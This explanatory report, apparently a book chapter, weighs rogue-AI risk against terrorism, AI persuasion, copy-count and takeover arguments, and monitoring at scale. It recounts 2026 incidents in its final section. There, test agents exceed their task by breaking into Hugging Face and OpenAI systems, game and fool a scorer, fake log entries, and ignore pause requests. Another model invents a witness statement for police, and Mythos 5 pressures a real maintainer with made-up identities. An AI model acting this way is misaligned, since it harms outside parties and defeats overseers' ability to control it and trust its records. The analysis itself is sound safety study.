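A rogue AI wouldn't need recruits for anything it could do on a computer. For physical work it would need people, at least until robots are much better, and it would have to persuade, pay or deceive them. AI systems are already very good at persuading people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British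 policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the AI was limited to human typing speeds and message lengths, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, against about 12 when limited, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

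In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

Agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a small bonus is far from joining a murder plot. The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A recruit to violence has to stay committed for at least that long. However, a chatbot could talk to the same person every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

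An AI might make up for weak persuasion by talking to many people. If only one conversation in 100,000 produced a willing helper, ten million conversations would produce 100. But nearly ten million other people would have heard the pitch and turned it down, and any of them could report it. An AI trying to recruit openly would therefore probably give itself away.

An AI could more plausibly rely on helpers who don't know what they are helping with. Criminals already use "money mules", people who pass on stolen funds and often believe they have found an ordinary job. An AI with some money could hire people the same way and split the work so that no single task looked suspicious. The shortage of people willing to kill would then limit it much less than it limits a terrorist group, although the evidence for this comes from human crime, not from anything an AI has done on a large scale.

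### Keeping the secret

Each new member can also expose the plot by talking carelessly, changing sides or carrying a phone that the police have tapped. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. A group of five then has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its secret for the year, while a group of 100 has only a 13 per cent chance. A group with all the skills it needs will therefore often be too large to stay hidden.

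Attacks in the West fit this pattern. People acting alone committed 93 per cent of the deadly ones in the past five years, and the Institute for Economics & Peace found them three times more likely to succeed than groups. Part of that difference may be because lone attackers tend to choose simpler attacks. Still, it suggests that terrorists usually have to give up either secrecy or ability.

An AI might escape this choice, because many copies of one system could do the work of a large group without involving anyone who might feel guilty and call the police. But a developer can record every message its agents send and every command they run, which police can't do with a human conspiracy. The need for secrecy would probably limit an AI tightly while it ran on its developer's machines, and much less once it ran on computers that nobody was watching.

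Current systems don't appear able to hide well enough for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, concealing their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios adds that some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, and a later chapter discusses those incidents.

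### Skilled hands

Aum's failures with biology raise the question of whether an AI adviser could have supplied the missing skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

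The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent) succeeded at all three, which is not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. A combined analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers,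 but only weak evidence that they gave no help, and it can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree, arguing from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the trial measured the average effect on beginners, most of whom failed with or without help, while the examples show what may be possible for an unusually able and determined person. Terrorism policy has to account for such people, but examples can't show how many there are or how often they would fail.

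For a rogue AI, the trial's setup matters as much as its result. The participants directed the work and had to know what to ask, and nobody made them use the models well. An AI pursuing its own plan could give the instructions itself and look for helpers who were already skilled. But it could not feel what its helpers were doing with their hands, and it would have to find experts who shared its purpose or failed to notice it, which experts are less likely to do than beginners. The shortage of skilled people therefore still limits an AI in laboratory work, perhaps as much as it limited Aum.

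None of this applies to breaking into computers, which requires no physical work. The AI already has hacking skills that most terrorist groups lack, and a laboratory trial provides no reassurance about those.

### Capture, death and money

Fear of death keeps most sympathisers from carrying out attacks, though suicide attackers show that it doesn't stop everyone. The threat of arrest also deters people, and arrests prevent those who are caught from acting. Japanese police raided Aum's compounds two days after the subway attack and soon arrested its leaders. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 others in 2018.

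We have no good evidence that an AI would fear anything. Deterrence might still work on a system that pursued some goal, because discovery would end the pursuit, but the system might wait until it was harder to stop instead of giving up. Arrest also stops a terrorist from acting, and shutdown can do the same to an AI. Engineers can shut down a system that runs in one place, whether or not it fears being shut down. Stopping it is much harder if copies are running elsewhere, a problem that doesn't arise with a captured terrorist.

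Lack of money has seldom been the main obstacle for terrorists. The official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 estimated that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000. Aum was much richer and killed far fewer people. A rogue AI would have different expenses, chiefly computing power. It couldn't legally own a company or open a bank account in its own name, so it would have to steal, earn money under a false identity or use a human front. Terrorist-finance rules might catch some of this, because they already require banks to verify their customers' identities. A shortage of money would probably do more to limit how many copies an AI could run than to prevent it from attempting a single attack.

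### Aims that stop short of mass killing

Even terrorists with enough people, skill and money rarely try to kill as many as they can. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this is because members join largely for companionship and status, which a group can provide without winning or killing many people. Terrorist groups hardly ever get what they say they want, yet they keep using methods that fail, and they often fight rivals with nearly the same programme. Gwern cites the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that 28 groups had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 stated policy aims. If members mainly wanted political change, they would presumably have tried something else.

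The argument may be too strong, because people persist with losing strategies for many reasons, including anger and bad judgement. But it explains why such groups put so little effort into becoming more destructive.

In the online discussion *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, one contributor uses Gwern's essays to dismiss the fear that someone will use advanced AI to cause as much suffering as possible. The contributor argues that anyone who wanted to do this, and would sacrifice a lot for it, already has more effective ways to cause suffering than a mass shooting. Since attackers don't use them, such people must barely exist. The person who started the discussion replies that individuals have had almost no opportunity to cause destruction on a world scale, and that one such person among eight billion might be enough. Both points have some force, since such people have been very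 rare but Aum shows that some exist.

The same person estimates a one in eight chance that a malicious individual would take over the world if AI improves extremely fast. The estimate assigns a probability of one half each to such a person existing, obtaining the necessary code and using it successfully. Because one half is used here only for lack of knowledge, the result depends on how many conditions the story is split into. Ten conditions would give about one in 1,000.

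Gwern's argument mostly doesn't apply to a rogue AI, because the restraint he describes comes from human motives. An AI has no comrades to impress and would gain nothing from belonging to a failing movement. If it had a harmful aim, it would presumably choose methods because they worked. But it would also lack the humiliation, desire for revenge and loyalty that lead people into terrorism. The absence of this restraint makes a hostile AI more dangerous, but it doesn't make an AI more likely to be hostile. The chance of an attempt, the first factor in the expected-harm formula, has to be estimated from evidence about how developers train these systems, not from the history of terrorism.

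### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

No terrorist group has ever come close to threatening the human species. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from RAND, an American research institute that works mainly on security, examines whether an AI could. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

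The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. An AI that somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would cause a cataclysm, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Disease was a more plausible threat, but an illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach communities that had deliberately isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but the team thought that secret industrial production of much more potent greenhouse gases could eventually leave none.

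An AI would need four things for any of these routes, and the team judged that it would fail if it lacked even one:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died

Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident. He also says it is not absurd to think that AI could one day kill everyone, and that a developer might create a system with all four of these abilities without meaning to.

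Critics say the study makes the task too hard by assuming that humans are still in charge. A system that had already taken control of society could indeed take its time and wouldn't need to hide, but it would first have to win control from governments and companies that were resisting it. The critics' scenario therefore depends on dominance, which the sceptics doubt.

The fourth requirement looks the furthest from being met in 2026. Power stations, chip factories and data centres all need human workers, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. An AI with the goal of staying in operation would therefore have a reason to avoid causing extinction while it depended on those workers. It would not have the same reason to avoid a disaster that killed a million people, or even a hundred million, but left the electricity on. The RAND team deliberately set aside disasters of that size,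 and much of the case for special concern is about them.

Vermeer mostly recommends measures that aren't specific to AI, such as fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These would work against a rogue AI, another group like Aum or a reckless government, and nobody has to decide which is most dangerous. He also favours research on AI safety. Informants and arrests are of little use against a rogue AI, so someone has to work out how to detect one and shut it down.

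## Could AIs no cleverer than people be dangerous through numbers alone?

Terrorist groups grow by recruiting, which is slow and gives the police a chance to infiltrate them, whereas AI developers can multiply a system by loading it onto more chips. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses the danger of this ease of copying in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks AI systems with ordinary human abilities, and not only the far cleverer machines of most AI disaster stories, could defeat humanity because there could soon be so many of them.

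### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky considers an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that such a system takes far more computing power to train than to run. By his calculation, once training ends, the developer could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies of the system for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

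He treats this as only a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find cheaper ways to run themselves, and might eventually number in the billions. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would have good reason to worry about those people even if none of them was a genius and none could come here.

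The argument works only if the copies match skilled people at most kinds of computer work, share a hostile aim, and coordinate with one another. Karnofsky assumes the hostility and coordination for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for them to other essays. In terms of the expected-harm formula, he is estimating the chance that an attempt would succeed, not the chance that AI systems would make one.

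### Counting the copies

A copy-year is one copy of an AI system running for one year. The calculation is:

copy-years = training computation / (computation per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. He assumed 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first number by the second, and then by the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, gives about 320 million copy-years. These inputs are for a system that arrives around 2036, which is early by the standards of Cotra's report. Her central estimates would have given even more copies.

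No developer has announced a training run close to that size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* explains that this figure is rough because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

A reasonable illustrative figure for running one copy is 10¹³ operations per second. Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word each. A model that needs 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token would use roughly 10¹³ per second to write 35 tokens per second, a typical speed for a commercial model. At that rate, the computation used to train Grok 4 could run about 1.6 million copies for a year.

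That is 200 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure. Grok 4 took 2,000 times less computation to train than his imagined system, but each copy costs a tenth as much to run. The result changes in direct proportion to either input:

| Training computation | Operations per second per copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹² | 16 million |
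| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

In practice, the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it tend to rise together, because larger models need more of both. A developer who doubles a model's size will usually double its training data too, which quadruples the training computation but only doubles the computation needed to run each copy. The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of the training computation. By this rule, a training run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's would give about 45 times as many copy-years, or roughly 70 million.

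However, the compute needed to run each copy may not rise that much. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects more efficient methods to keep it roughly flat as models improve. The compute from the same training run would then be enough for 3.2 billion copy-years. So even someone who knew the exact size of future training runs could be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of 45.

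### How many could run on existing chips?

Another approach starts from the chips that companies already have. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch first estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million workers.

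But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. That implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, over three times the staff of the world's largest employer. However, this estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

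The Grok 4 calculation gives a similar number. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760, so 1.6 million copies working at human pace would do the work of about 7 million people. The close match is partly luck, since some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A more recent estimate, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), covers far more hardware: 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running a large open model, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained about 8,000 tokens of text for the model to read, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per copy, that is about 570 million copies in the first case and 14 million in the second. The lower figure is a better guide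 to agents, because they build up a lot of text during long tasks. Judging by GPT-5's results in METR's tests, a copy running at that speed would do the work of somewhere between an eighth of a person and slightly more than one.

Copies can also think faster than people do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. For work that divides easily, they would match 50 million copies running at human speed. But the forecast is about superintelligent systems, so it doesn't describe Karnofsky's case.

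The fleets that companies have disclosed are much smaller. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. That is three times the number of followers Aum Shinrikyo had in Japan and roughly a sixth of Google's workforce. The figure covers only one platform at one company.

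Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calculates that hundreds of millions of AI systems with traits such as lasting goals and a stable personality could exist by the early 2030s, although the number could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. He expects consumer demand to limit their numbers more than computing power does. Most would probably be virtual friends, personal assistants or computer game characters. Such a population could be as large as Karnofsky's and still be far less dangerous, because its members would be busy with millions of unrelated conversations.

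Current systems also fall short of Karnofsky's assumption about skill. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A company's staff can do the tasks its AI can't, but a rogue fleet would have to manage without staff. It could still do a lot of damage through tasks AI is already good at, such as finding flaws in software.

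### Where human power comes from

Grace doubts that intelligence is the main source of human power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average twenty-first-century American who can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob is better off because people have shared and saved their discoveries for thousands of years, and because he can cooperate with strangers through banks, markets and the internet. An AI only as clever as a person would achieve very little without similar help.

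Grace makes the same point about large projects. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore speed up one research project considerably, but it wouldn't outdo a whole society. She argues that an AI would have to be on the scale of a society to do that.

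This is a strong objection to stories about a lone machine genius, but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, which already assumes an AI population on that scale. Epoch's 7 million digital workers would match the headcount of 70 Manhattan Projects. AI systems can also read most of what people have written, and even Grace guesses that they are better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. But the headcount comparison overstates what the AIs could do. Millions of copies could have replaced the Manhattan Project's physicists, but most of its workers were building and operating enormous plants, and the copies couldn't have done the physical labor.

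Grace's point about social position is harder to answer. What people can get from society depends on whether they have a job, money, legal rights and others who listen to them. AI systems receive no wages and own no property, so the proceeds of their work go to their owners. A company that runs a million obedient copies becomes more powerful, while the copies gain nothing they could use against it.

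Karnofsky expects hostile copies to overcome this by earning money, since each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or trader. The profits would probably be smaller than he suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If a rogue fleet could charge human rates, each hour it sold would pay for at least five more. The first AI to enter a market might get rich this way, but a rogue fleet's customers could buy the same work from a legitimate AI company for little more than it costs to produce. The fleet could steal instead, at a greater risk of discovery.

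The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can limit an AI's power even as its capability grows. An organisation decides which accounts, machines and decisions it entrusts to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to want evidence that a system works reliably in minor roles before giving it important ones. They also recommend monitoring AI systems and restricting their access to what each task requires.

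These precautions are sensible and would make a rogue fleet much weaker. But an agent with little access is less useful, so businesses have a reason to grant more. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may also gain access that nobody gave it.

Large numbers make monitoring harder too. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action that agents on the platform try to take. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of these reach a human. People can't supervise this many agents themselves, so withholding power from them already depends largely on other automated systems.

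### Would the copies work together?

Copies of one model are identical when they start work, so a hostile aim picked up in training could be present in all of them. If the aim came from an odd instruction or a long, confusing task, only a few copies would have it. If one agent in 1,000 on Anthropic's platform turned hostile this way, there would be 30 hostile agents, and nearly 30,000 others could help catch them. Karnofsky's scenario depends on something that affects most of the copies at once.

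The low rate of blocked actions at Anthropic fits occasional misbehaviour better than a shared hostile aim, but it isn't conclusive. Many of those actions may have been innocent mistakes. Karnofsky would also predict a low rate, because he expects hostile systems to behave well most of the time while they wait for a chance to act together.

Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 50 people working independently each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5 per cent. But running 50 copies of a model is no better than running one if they all fail for the same reason. Developers can give the copies different instructions, and the copies' answers vary somewhat at random, so a real group of copies will fall somewhere between these two cases. Like a corporation's staff, the copies would help most with jobs that can be split into separate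 parts, such as checking a million computers for a known flaw. Shared weaknesses could also help defenders, because a test that exposes one hostile copy may expose the rest.

It would be unwise to assume that the copies would fail to cooperate. The AI teams that Shen and colleagues tested met their business goals better than single agents did, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (described in the next chapter). Still, cooperating on one task for a few days is much easier than sustaining a secret plan for years across millions of copies while people retrain and replace the models.

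### Rivals and the off switch

Companies and governments could maintain a balance of power by defending themselves with their own AI, and Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks the objection fails if AI systems in general have different goals from humans and are willing to side with one another. The outcome would then depend only on how the number and resources of all the AIs compared with those of humans.

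That is true if the AIs form such an alliance, but doing so requires much more than cooperation among copies of one model does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their systems separately and compete with one another. Because the companies use similar methods, their systems might go wrong in similar ways, but two systems with bad goals would still need a reason to trust each other.

Without an alliance between companies, a rogue fleet would be badly short of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used for the most advanced AI. Even if all of OpenAI's systems turned hostile and somehow kept the company's chips, others would still control most of the world's AI hardware.

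Paul Christiano has argued that defenders whose AI is just as good can copy any strategy the attackers use, so each side should end up with influence roughly in proportion to its resources. This is somewhat reassuring about a permanent takeover, but less so about a single catastrophe, because destroying things often takes fewer resources than protecting them. A fleet of AIs running on 1 per cent of the world's chips could do terrible damage even if it eventually lost.

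People could also switch off the hardware. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder hostile AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way to secure machines that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down, possibly with the help of human allies. He doesn't think running only a few advanced systems would be safe either, because a single one that escaped would find plenty of spare hardware and little competition for it.

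Spare hardware is scarce at the moment. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly 10 times a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4 times. A rogue fleet would mostly have to take capacity that paying customers were using, and somebody would probably notice.

The copies are also cheap to run only because many of them run together on very large machines. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's estimate, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more than a home computer's memory. The chips have to read the model from memory for each new token, but a single reading can serve hundreds of users at once. Epoch calculates that a rack of 72 chips becomes steadily more efficient until about 870 users are sharing it.

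A fleet scattered across stolen machines would lose much of this efficiency and be far smaller than the copy-year calculation suggests. In big data centres it could stay large, but engineers there could cut off its electricity. It would face much the same choice between size and secrecy as a terrorist group. As models become smaller and more efficient, it will be easier for a fleet to be both large and hidden.

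Shutting down a data centre works only if someone realises in time that it is necessary and is willing to accept the disruption. That disruption grows as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI. An emergency shutdown of all advanced AI would also disable the systems that might help to find a rogue AI.

On the evidence of 2026, numbers alone would not allow AI systems to defeat humanity. But a hostile fleet could plausibly have as much labour as a very large company or a national army without any of its members being cleverer than a skilled person. Sceptics who picture one program against all of Google are therefore making the wrong comparison. They are right that total power matters, and Karnofsky agrees. He argues that AI systems could gain such power by becoming numerous, so his argument gives little reason to fear a fleet that is small, poor and easy to switch off.

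## What have AI systems acting outside their instructions done so far?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The group was small, had little money, and ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off, but it broke into another company. The other incidents that became public in 2026 were smaller, and most also began as tests.

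### The attack on Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the METR report and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

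The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden text, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, under looser safeguards than it applies to its products. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed once they found a way to communicate.

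On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in a shared store of software packages. Over 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task without breaking into anything. However, some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so the group spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

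On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. METR concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers, and OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR's reading fits the evidence better, since OpenAI itself says most of the agents already had the hidden text. Either way, the attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer.

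The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. An OpenAI security alert flagged them on 19 July, and the company began stopping the runs.

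OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Agents began leaving each other messages in the same way on 12 May, during training, 68 days before the decisive alert. One internal team noticed in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what that team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

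### How well the agents cooperated

Karnofsky's argument depends on copies working together, and the July attack is the best evidence so far on whether they would. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a few per cent of them joined the attack. But 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of those quickly took part. Agents that never found the board had no chance to join, so the second figure is a better measure of how willing agents were.

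These models write out their reasoning as they work, so METR could read why they joined. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it might help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One agent acted as an organiser and, during the periods when it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

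The cooperation was far from perfect. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that a few refused to take part. The agents also had an obvious reason to help each other because they shared one practical problem. Most copies would get no such benefit from a plan to harm people.

Some of the agents tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7 per cent. The fakes it found were small trials. The agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but the faked entries would also mislead a person checking the records.

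METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report mentions every important redaction. Most importantly for the dispute over rogue AI, the agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

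### Anthropic's tests and the GitHub attack

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet. The models had been told they were attacking practice targets.

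The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed that it was on the open internet but then convinced itself otherwise, and an unreleased model stopped. Two of the three organisations had not detected the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, a count Willison (2026) quotes on his technology blog. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a company running a million such tests would expect roughly 43 break-ins. The rate can't be applied to AI use in general, because these models had instructions to hack something. It may also understate how often a model would attack a real target if it could, since most of the runs may never have given it the opportunity.

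Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes reviews published on 23 October by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July, AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack failed.

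Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 many times from one point in the transcript, and it launched the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued after repeated messages that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Its reasoning often acknowledged the possible harm, and it also often treated real targets as simulated. Behaviour that looks extremely rare across all of a model's work can therefore be its usual response to one kind of obstacle.

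In September Anthropic reported that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often in a simulation of one of the earlier Mythos 5 incidents, though still at rates it found concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That is somewhat reassuring, but Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that a real network was simulated.

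### Smaller cases

Incidents also occurred outside hacking tests. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes a set of minor ones that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, from other evaluations and from its staff's own use of Claude. When a university's online tool returned an error during a scientific analysis, one model found a flaw in the website and ran the calculation on the university's server. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness statement about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, so it never reached a detective.

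An OpenAI agent got past the controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) says the agent reached non-public files but that investigators found no patient records.

In March, a Meta employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Someone followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of internal data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* quotes Meta as saying that "no user data was mishandled".

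Some other attacks involving AI agents were misuse, because a human attacker gave the agent its goal. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that was told to steal login details from the AI company Perplexity. It spent two weeks trying and took secrets from two other firms. Spain's data protection authority has also reported a breach in which an agent altered personal records and took invoice data. An official quoted in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Help Net Security, 2026) stressed that the authority had only the victim's own notification to go on, so it would be premature to count that case as a rogue AI.

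### How large was the harm?

Ordinary cybercrime does far more damage than these AI incidents have. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, and many victims never report. Companies and terrorists have caused even worse disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. None of the AI incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone.

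Rogue AI has done little harm so far, as sceptics can fairly point out, but that reflects what the agents were trying to do more than what they could have done. In July they gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers across four regions. Someone who wanted to cause damage could have used that access to delete or corrupt data that many other companies rely on. The agents were looking for information about a scorer, and one Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

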